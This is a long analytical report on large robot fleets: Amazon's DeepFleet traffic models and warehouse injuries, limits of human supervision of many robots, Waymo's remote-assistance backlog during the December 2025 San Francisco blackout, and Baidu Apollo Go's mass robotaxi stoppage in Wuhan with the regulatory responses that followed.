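If Amazon's controller starts sending robots around predicted jams, some of those jams won't happen, and traffic will no longer follow the patterns in the training data. A good score on past data can't show how well the models would predict the new traffic. The table also compares the four designs only with each other, not with the planner Amazon already uses.

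### The 10% claim

The 10% figure comes from Amazon's June 2025 announcement, which gives no method, baseline or number of sites. Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, called it an estimate. *DEEPFLEET* doesn't contain the figure and describes applications for the warehouses as still in development.

Amazon's descriptions of DeepFleet have also varied. Amazon announced that DeepFleet "will improve" travel efficiency by 10%. In August 2025, Amazon Science wrote that the models could "already" help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, which increased the efficiency of robot deployments by 10%. But the end of the same article says that Amazon would first use the models to predict congestion, and that assigning robots to tasks was a longer-term goal.

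If the figure is right, it could be worth a lot. The number of robots a warehouse needs is the number of trips per second multiplied by the length of a trip in seconds. At 10 trips a second and 100 seconds a trip, a warehouse needs 1,000 robots. If trips take 90 seconds, it needs only 900. Or it could keep all 1,000 robots and make 11.1 trips a second, 11% more than before.

This assumes that the robots spend their whole cycle travelling. If a robot travels for only 60 of the 100 seconds and spends the rest lifting, waiting and standing at a station, a 10% cut in travel saves six seconds, and the warehouse still needs 940 robots. Extra trips are also useless if the workers at the stations are already at full capacity, since the robots will queue there.

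The congestion formula gives another way to check the claim. Better traffic management can at most reduce a trip to its free-flow time, so it can shorten trips by 10% on its own only if robots now lose at least 10% of their travel time to congestion. If a trip takes 100 seconds now and would take 80 in free flow, a 10% cut would halve the time lost, from 20 seconds to 10. That would be a big improvement for a system that Amazon's engineers had been refining for over a decade. Some of the gain could come from shorter journeys, though, because Amazon also says that DeepFleet will let it store products closer to customers.

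As of October 2026, no public measurement seems to settle the matter. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still reports the 10% figure only as the company's claim. Thubron's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce* reports that the number of packages Amazon moves per employee rose from about 175 in 2015 to about 3,870. But that article appeared just after Amazon introduced DeepFleet, so the increase can't be evidence of DeepFleet's effect.

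Amazon has published better evidence on some of its other robots. BTW Media reported in July 2026 on a trial of Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks items from pods. Vulcan succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts but completed only 4,690 of 6,561 requests, or 71.5%, because it had to skip many. DeepFleet needs a similar test, ideally one that counts completed orders with the system switched on and off on comparable floors.

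Operators would also want to know why a model predicts a jam in a particular place, especially if the controller will act on the prediction. Amazon has advertised for postdoctoral researchers to develop ways of interpreting the DeepFleet models, so it evidently considers this work unfinished.

### Injuries and the pace of work

Robots spare workers miles of walking, and Amazon says they also take over heavy lifting. But walking to the next shelf probably gave workers a short break between picks. At a station, the next pod may already be waiting. In the example above, a warehouse that keeps all 1,000 robots when trips get shorter can deliver 11% more pods. To handle the extra pods, either workers pick faster or Amazon adds stations and staff.

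The best evidence on injuries comes from a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, published in *ILR Review* in April 2025 and summarised in IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The researchers compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones, partly using records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, such as strains and repetitive-motion injuries. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase.

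These percentages don't show whether injuries rose overall, because that depends on how common each kind was before. A site that started with 100 of each would end up with 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries, 37 more in total. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been almost twice as common as non-severe ones. A drop in severe injuries could outweigh a larger rise in minor ones, although a "non-severe" injury can still leave someone on restricted duties.

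The researchers also read online comments by warehouse workers. Some described lighter physical work but picking targets two or three times as high as at conventional sites. IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破 100 万台，人类员工数量超 150 万人*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, adds that workers found the robotic sites more mentally draining. Nobody has verified these comments independently, and unhappy workers may be more likely to post.

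The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, also found higher injury rates at robotic sites, using data that Amazon had submitted to the US government for 2017 to 2020. The coalition campaigns against Amazon's working conditions, but its finding on overall rates is compatible with the *ILR Review* study. Both rely on data from before DeepFleet, so they can't show whether better traffic control has changed the pace of work.

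More recent figures cover Amazon as a whole. In 2024 it employed 39% of US warehouse workers but accounted for 56% of serious injuries, according to the coalition's figures in Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. That is about twice the rate in other companies' warehouses. A US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reached a similar result for the previous seven years, Infobae reports. Amazon replies that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries improved by 43% between 2019 and 2025. Both sides could be right, since Amazon's rate could have fallen a lot and still be higher than other companies'. None of these figures separates robotic sites from conventional ones, so they provide little evidence about the robots.

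Most of the robots that carry pods work in areas closed to people. Proteus, a robot that moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms, can drive among workers, but for now does so only in the dock areas of 25 US sites, according to Davey, in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push*. A new version, which Amazon plans to introduce in Europe in the first half of 2027, will be able to work across the warehouse floor. Workers will tell it in ordinary language what they need, and it will work out the priority, route and timing. Traffic will then be harder to predict, because the controller will have to allow for people who walk where they like. The floor model in *DEEPFLEET* includes robots, pods and packages, but not people.

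## The San Francisco blackout and the limits of human supervision

A stopped warehouse robot delays some parcels, but a driverless taxi stopped in the road can hold up an ambulance. Robotaxi companies therefore employ people to help the cars remotely in situations the software may not handle correctly. Each person covers many cars, which works as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began sending requests for help faster than people could answer them.

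### How many robots one person can supervise

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention and how long it takes a person to get it going again:

fan-out = (time a robot runs unattended / time it needs attention) + 1

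If a robot runs for 90 seconds on its own and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 90/10 + 1 = 10. The person spends 10 seconds on each robot in turn and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again.

The estimate is easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so it can run unattended for longer while getting less done. They also expect each robot to take up more attention as the group grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If that raises the attention time from 10 to 15 seconds, the fan-out drops from ten to seven.

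Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common versions of the estimate and found both too high. They attribute this to people misjudging how long a robot can manage alone. A nervous supervisor who returns to each robot after 40 seconds, when it could have run for 90, can handle only five.

The formula also assumes that the robots stop at different times. If all ten stop at once, the last one waits 90 seconds before anyone looks at it. That delay hardly matters for robots mapping an empty building, but it would matter at a busy crossing.

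### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The exercise ran from 3 to 19 November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Drones and small ground robots had to search the site, deal with mock enemies and explosives, and find and secure a target.

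The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the site, and gave orders such as to survey a particular building. A central computer chose suitable vehicles nearby and turned the order into instructions, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, so the commander often only had to start its next stage. This hybrid control explains much of the result, because the commander mostly dealt with a handful of groups and tasks, and rarely with single robots.

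In the main shifts, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, so it passed 100 only when the simulated vehicles were counted. The team had hoped to bring at least 250 real vehicles but ended up with 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The largest shift used 140 of them, but two commanders shared the work.

To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 scores, 3.2% reached that level, which is about half an hour in 17 hours of work. The commanders often crossed the threshold but still completed their missions.

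This figure has several limitations. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to build the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload with an average from a model of a different task. An average can't show when the commander had too much to look at, and with that many moving vehicles, those may have been the hardest moments. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values around the average. "A single human" refers only to command, as other people swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the central computer.

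The mock enemies did disable many of the swarm's vehicles at once, early in the missions. But the disabled vehicles didn't have to wait for the commander to answer a question. Drones flew back and landed by themselves, and ground robots drove to a "medic" station that could revive them, or back to the launch area if the swarm hadn't found the station yet.

Later trials had less dramatic results. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) measured the workload of pilots supervising delivery drones for the company Wing, in conditions labelled 10 and 24, presumably the number of drones. Average scores stayed well below the overload threshold of 60. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people monitored simulated swarms that grew or shrank between rounds. Small changes barely affected their performance, but after a small decrease they felt about as burdened as before,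 so a supervisor may need time to recover when the load eases.

### What happened on 20 December

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but when a car is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a team of people called remote assistance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the helper tells the car the safest action but doesn't take over, and the car then normally continues by itself.

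The cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in turn. Sometimes a car asks a helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer before moving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

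Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. The mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, add some detail. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained them, and Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) carries its report. Together they give this timeline:

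| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is keeping a fire engine from a fire |
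| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana texts that all the locations the mayor reported are clear |

The cars coped for about five hours before the trouble started. Waymo did not explain the sudden change in its filing. The sun set at around 5 pm, which may have made the crossings harder for the cars to interpret, but that is a guess.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to come and retrieve it.

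SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers, so dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate for dark signals.

The stops had serious consequences, even if most were short. According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut. City officials also complained about Waymo's slow replies, one of which took almost an hour. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency crews had to move and declines to speculate about other effects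 on their work.

### Why the queue grew

The cars all relied on the same limited number of people, and the blackout made every car need their help more often. No central controller broke down, and the cars were working as designed, unlike the robotaxis in Wuhan that stopped in a system failure in 2026. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the cars can need more help than those people can give.

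Suppose a company has 800 cars, and its helpers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes of driving. That makes 20 requests a minute, half of what the helpers can handle, so hardly any car waits for long.

In a blackout, each car sends a request for help after only 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the helpers can answer, so a queue forms. Waiting cars don't drive, so they don't run into new problems. The queue stops growing once only 400 cars are still moving, because they send 40 requests a minute and the helpers can answer that many. The other 400 cars each wait 10 minutes for an answer.

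| Each car asks after driving for | Requests per minute if all cars are moving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 20 | Hardly any | Very short |
| 15 minutes | 53 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The fan-out formula gives the same result. If an answer takes a helper 15 seconds, ten helpers can give 40 answers a minute. With 40 minutes between requests from each car, one helper can look after 161 cars, and ten can look after 1,610, twice the size of the fleet. With 10 minutes between requests, one helper can look after only 41 cars, and ten can look after 410. A company that based its staffing on ordinary days would have thought it had more helpers than it needed.

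The queue also builds quickly in this example, with about 250 cars waiting after the first ten minutes. Once the signals come back and the cars again drive for 40 minutes between requests, the helpers need about 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

Delays could be worse on real streets, because the example leaves out traffic. A car waiting at a crossing blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may be robotaxis too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed this in pictures from the blackout. If one robotaxi is stuck behind another, answering the rear car first achieves nothing. Smith argues that this is hard to sort out if the company treats each car as independent instead of part of a larger system. He also suspected, before Waymo had published its explanation, that robotaxi companies have poor methods for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many. Delays could then spiral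 beyond what the shortage of helpers alone would cause.

In the example, a company that answers strictly in order of arrival leaves a car in front of a fire engine waiting 10 minutes, the same as a car on a quiet corner. Moving the car in front of the fire engine to the head of the queue would solve that problem and barely delay the others. Waymo told the March hearing that it was setting up a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests that Smith had a point.

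Human drivers also get slow and confused at dark traffic signals, but each decides alone, so they don't all wait for an answer from the same few people. Human attention ran short in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face too, when people did not follow the messages between OpenAI's agents in time.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. It then changed the system so that staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should reduce the number of requests they send. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also sets off an internal alert, so that the company can react sooner than it did in December, when almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

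Having the cars send fewer requests can help as much as hiring more helpers. In the invented example, if the cars drove for 25 minutes between requests instead of 10, they would send at most 32 a minute, which the existing helpers could handle. But this also reduces human supervision. A car that no longer checks with a human before crossing has to make the right decision on its own, in the same conditions where its designers once wanted a human to confirm it.

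Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, worries more about future emergencies. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he calls the blackout "just a shot across the bow" and argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, and Smith points out that without a connection, the cars couldn't get help no matter how many helpers were on duty.

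Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both favour additional permits for fleets above a certain size. The queue example supports this. The invented company would have just managed the blackout with 400 cars, but it got into trouble because it had doubled its fleet without a matching increase in staff.

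Smith has a more basic objection. A driverless vehicle that can't continue normally is supposed to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. He has argued for years that the industry's standard for classifying automated vehicles should set a minimum for what counts as safe enough. Companies describe their robotaxis as level 4, which means the vehicle can reach safety without a person. If a car stops in a traffic lane until somebody answers, in a way that a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, for vehicles that still depend on a person to take over. The disabled drones at Fort Campbell, which flew home and landed, would pass his test more easily than a taxi waiting in the middle of a crossing.

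Waymo argues that its cars crossed the great majority of dark signals without trouble, and that the main causes of the gridlock were the scale of the power cut and the number of dead signals. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders can't check how close the company is to its limits, because at the March hearing it refused to disclose how many remote helpers it has per car. It also wouldn't say how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

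### California's response

California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether robotaxis are safe enough for public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether they can carry paying passengers. Both agencies said after the blackout that they were looking into it. The Department of Motor Vehicles also said it was drafting rules on the safety and responsiveness of remote drivers.

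At a commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure of 1,593 stops three weeks later in the filing, where it also argued that the blackout raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. The commission had asked about a maximum response time for staff who help passengers. Waymo opposed one, saying that staffing needs change as a fleet grows and its cars improve.

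The Department of Motor Vehicles had approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, and Waymo applied for the commission's approval in January. San Diego's public transport operator objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, and cited San Francisco as an example. In May, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and its messages to riders, and on 14 August 2026 the staff approved the expansion.

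The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff could only judge whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. The Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for deciding whether the cars could operate safely on the road, and wider policy belonged in a separate rulemaking. Each step follows from the law, but the result is odd because the Department had approved the expansion before the blackout, and the Commission, which decided afterwards, couldn't take blocked streets into account.

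Cities have even less say. The commission had earlier refused to give them a veto over robotaxi services because it didn't want a patchwork of local rules. On the night of the blackout, the mayor of San Francisco texted the locations of stopped cars to Mawakana, who answered the first messages with a thumbs-up emoji. The mayor seems not to have learned that the service had stopped until about two hours later.

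### More jams in 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on the Fourth of July. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars idling in the holiday gridlock ran out of battery and held up traffic for hours. Two weeks later, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for robotaxis during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

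In November, a storm flooded parts of the city. Several robotaxis couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, adds that state regulators had barred the company's cars from California's freeways the day before, after a series of safety incidents.

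Neither report lists a backlog of questions to remote helpers as a cause, so the changes Waymo made after the blackout may have worked for blackouts. But marking a region as having no power doesn't help when car batteries run down or streets flood. In July and November, as in December, one event affected many cars at once, and each time the previous fix didn't cover that event.

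## The Wuhan robotaxi stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a large city in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet and AI company Baidu. Nothing unusual had happened on the streets, and the fault seems to have been in Baidu's own system, whereas Waymo's trouble in San Francisco had started with a power cut outside Waymo's control. Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have explained the Wuhan stoppage publicly since.

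### The evening of 31 March

The police began receiving calls about stopped cars at 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Some cars had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to get the passengers out, and towed the cars away. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that all passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April. The police then said that no one was injured and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system malfunction.

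Passengers' accounts differ a lot. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped after turning a corner. A message on the screen promised staff within five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed the network and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away.

A passenger named Lu was in a car that stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with lorries driving past on both sides. In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*, a report from Hong Kong, he says the SOS button was no use and his calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. At about 10 pm the car drove itself to the edge of the road, and an hour later the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. He gave Wang (2026) a slightly different account in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility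 at scale*, saying the car pulled over only after the SOS system had responded. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) mentions a passenger, possibly also Lu, who called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

At least one SOS button worked, so TechNode's statement that the buttons failed is too sweeping. Perhaps too many people were calling too few support agents, much as Waymo's cars had overloaded their human helpers. A network fault could also have cut off some calls.

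The robotaxis' doors still opened, according to a traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Many reports describe the passengers as trapped.

The officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100, and Carscoops (2026) gives about 200. Reports of the fleet's size also differ. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400 cars for Wuhan, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000. The stoppage could therefore have affected anywhere from less than a tenth of the fleet to half of it.

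The reports of collisions can be consistent with the police statement, because a car can hit another without injuring anyone. TechNode reports several rear-end collisions, and Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other cars had hit from behind. Gizmodo's *Getting stuck inside a glitching robotaxi is a whole new thing* (2026) reproduces a post by the journalist Zeyi Yang with dashcam footage of one crash. Some collisions very likely happened, but no official count has appeared.

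### Lost connection or bad command

Most Chinese accounts blame a lost connection. In its July article, 凤凰网 states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred a similar cause. He told Wang that when many cars stop together, a breakdown in communication with the central system is more likely than a failure of the driving software. Both passengers also said customer service blamed the network, though it may do so for many faults.

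Nikkei Asia published a different explanation in April. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, Nikkei Asia reported that investigators had provisionally found that Baidu's engineers ordered moving cars to stop on the spot to collect data. Carscoops attributes the same claim to an unnamed source. If this claim is right, the connection was working well enough for the cars to receive the order.

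A passenger named Zhou told reporters that her car warned of a problem from the start of the ride and then drove for more than ten minutes before it stopped, according to HK01. That sounds somewhat more like a fault that got worse than a simple stop command. But it is one person's memory of a frightening evening, and her car may have had a different problem from the others.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the connection failed, Baidu needs better backup links and cars that can handle a lost connection. If the engineers sent a bad order, even those cars would have carried it out. Baidu would need limits on who can command the whole fleet, and a rule that any new command goes to one car first, then to ten, then to the rest.

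On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings. Nikkei expected a final version by the end of May. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported on 23 July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily still found no explanation from Baidu in September. In November, Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) quoted Baidu's founder as saying the service was about ten times as safe as human drivers. No official account of the stoppage seems to have appeared by then.

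### When a safe stop is dangerous

In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a driverless car can stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder, or leave the road and park. If its cameras have failed, stopping in the lane may be the best option, because it would have to change lanes blind. But a car that has only lost its connection can still detect the road and steer. Lu's car eventually drove itself to the edge of the road, so it could do both at least by then.

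The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr argues that a safe stop may be right for a single car, but that dozens of cars stopping at once endanger a whole city's traffic (cited in 김, 2026, *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*). TechNode's analysts likewise suspect that the designers hadn't allowed for a mass failure.

This understates the danger of a single stopped car, at least on a fast road. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop. If a lorry ahead swerves and reveals a stopped taxi only 50 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 60 kilometres per hour. In San Francisco, by contrast, most of Waymo's cars stopped in or near crossings, where the traffic was slow.

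When many cars stop at once, they create dangers that a single stopped car doesn't. Two taxis side by side can block a two-lane road, and the jam behind them delays crews heading to other stopped taxis. Passengers can't all get help at the same time. A designer who tests one car on a track will see it stop neatly with its hazard lights on and may conclude that the manoeuvre works.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

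Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies use central cloud systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance. A failure in one of these shared systems can be much worse than separate failures in individual cars, even if the same number of cars stop on average.

Suppose a company has 100 cars, and each breaks down on 1% of days, independently of the others. On average, one car stops per day. Now suppose instead that the cars never break down by themselves but all depend on one link, which fails on 1% of days. The average is still one stopped car per day, because all 100 cars stop on 1% of days.

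| | Each car fails independently | All cars depend on one link |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stopped cars per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no stopped cars | 37% | 99% |
| Days with five or more stopped cars | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days with all 100 stopped | Practically never | 1%, or three or four a year |

If the cars fail independently, the chance that all 100 stop on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 100, which is a decimal point followed by 199 zeros and a one. A day with ten stopped cars would come about once in 36,000 years. The company could plan for four or five breakdowns a day and almost never have more.

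Simultaneous failures also do more harm on average than independent ones, even when the number of breakdowns is the same. Suppose the company has ten rescue crews, and each needs half an hour to reach a car and remove it. If the failures are independent, nearly every stopped car is gone in half an hour, so 100 breakdowns block the roads for a total of about 50 hours. If all 100 cars stop together, the crews need ten rounds to remove them. The last cars wait five hours, and the total rises to 275 hours, more than five times as long.

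A good safety record can hide this risk. If the cars have their independent faults and the link also fails on one day in 1,000, the average number of stopped cars rises only from 1 per day to about 1.1. Hardly anyone would notice the difference until the whole fleet stopped, which would happen about once every three years. So even if Robin Li's claim that Apollo Go is ten times as safe as human drivers is true, we can infer very little from it about the chance of another stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

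A second link helps a lot if it fails independently of the first. Two such links that each fail on 1% of days would both be down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But a backup often shares something with the main link, such as a server or a software update. If one failure in ten disables both links, the fleet stops about once every two and a half years.

Another option is to divide the fleet into four groups of 25 cars, each with its own servers. The average stays at one stopped car per day, but a typical failure stops 25 cars instead of 100, and the ten crews can clear those in an hour and a half. The groups would have to get their software updates at different times, or one bad update could still stop them all.

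The Wuhan stoppage doesn't fit the simple example perfectly. The failure of a link that every car needed should have stopped every car on the road, yet some estimates of the fleet's size are ten times the reported number of stopped cars. Most of the fleet may have been parked or charging, or the fault may have affected only some of the cars.

### The freeze and the restart

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended all rides in Wuhan. Officials from several ministries then met city officials and eight self-driving companies, including Baidu and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide, and told them to check their own systems.

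In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had also stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles. Its unnamed sources said companies could no longer add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Existing services elsewhere carried on. The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*).

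It was at least the second permit freeze connected with Baidu. Regulators had withheld permits for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that the robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. Hu's *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* also points to another reason for concern in 2026, an accident in the city of Zhuzhou in which a car from the company Hello injured someone.

If the companies all run their fleets through a central cloud, regulators had reason to ask whether one company's failure could happen to the others. Freezing every company kept the number of cars exposed to such a failure from growing while regulators asked, though it may look unfair to punish them all for one company's failure.

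The industry review finished in late June, and permits began to return gradually in some cities in July. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents had been posting pictures of Apollo Go cars on the road since early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August people could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes a cautious return in the suburbs, away from the busiest parts of the city. Passengers in one district got rides without trouble, while in another the app took orders but no car came.

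The authorities may know what went wrong and may have told the other companies. But without a published cause, outside engineers can't check whether the repair deals with it, and cities in other countries where Baidu plans to operate can't learn from it. California at least made Waymo file a count of its stopped cars and an explanation, though that took six weeks.

### What the new standard requires

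On 30 July 2026, China issued its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). The ministry had been working on the new standard before the stoppage, and public comment on an earlier draft closed on 13 April, so it isn't simply a response to the stoppage.

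The version of the standard submitted for approval in June covers lost connections. According to 凤凰网, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself. Internet Info Agency (2026) likewise writes that a level 4 system must manage risks without relying on remote assistance to drive. New models must comply from the day the standard takes effect, and models that already have approval get until 1 August 2028. News reports on the final standard don't quote the clause on lost connections, so its wording may have changed between June and July.

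The clause's effect depends mostly on what counts as "reasonable", because a car can also stop in the fast lane by itself. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the earlier draft required a vehicle to be able to change lanes and reach a place where it can stop without obstructing traffic when a human user can't take over. If the final standard applies this to driverless taxis that lose their connection, a car that stops in the middle of a ring road while its sensors still work would clearly fail.

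Sidley found the draft full of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which leave a lot to the officials who approve each model. The requirements for level 4 were also shorter and less specific than those for level 3, although a level 4 car may have nobody in the driver's seat. The general test is whether the system is at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. This test is sensible for one car, and it also rules out much of what happened in Wuhan, because a human driver who loses phone signal keeps driving. But Sidley's summary mentions no limit on how many vehicles a single fault may stop.

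Manufacturers must, however, give regulators a safety file describing the system's architecture and risks. With the Wuhan stoppage in mind, an official reading the file could ask what all the cars depend on and what each car would do if that became unavailable.

Some cities have added rules on rescue. According to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require a minimal-risk response, and staff must set out for an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer may normally watch only one car, or up to three with permission, so 100 cars need at least 34 officers on duty. Such staffing should prevent a queue like San Francisco's, but the officers can't do much if the link between them and the cars is down. Sending staff to 100 cars within 15 minutes would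 also take far more crews than a company needs on a normal day.

### The cost of more independent cars

To get itself off the road, a car needs enough computing power on board, an up-to-date map and a way of finding a safe place to stop. Every car in the fleet needs these, whereas one central server can be shared. This gives Chinese robotaxi companies a strong incentive to move work to the cloud, since they compete partly on low cost. The Straits Times reported in April that the two listed in the US, Pony.ai and WeRide, had yet to make a profit. But these cars already steer, brake and change lanes by themselves, so enabling them to pull over without help would probably add little to the cost of each car. Finding a place to stop is harder on an elevated road with no shoulder, where the car may have to continue to the next exit.

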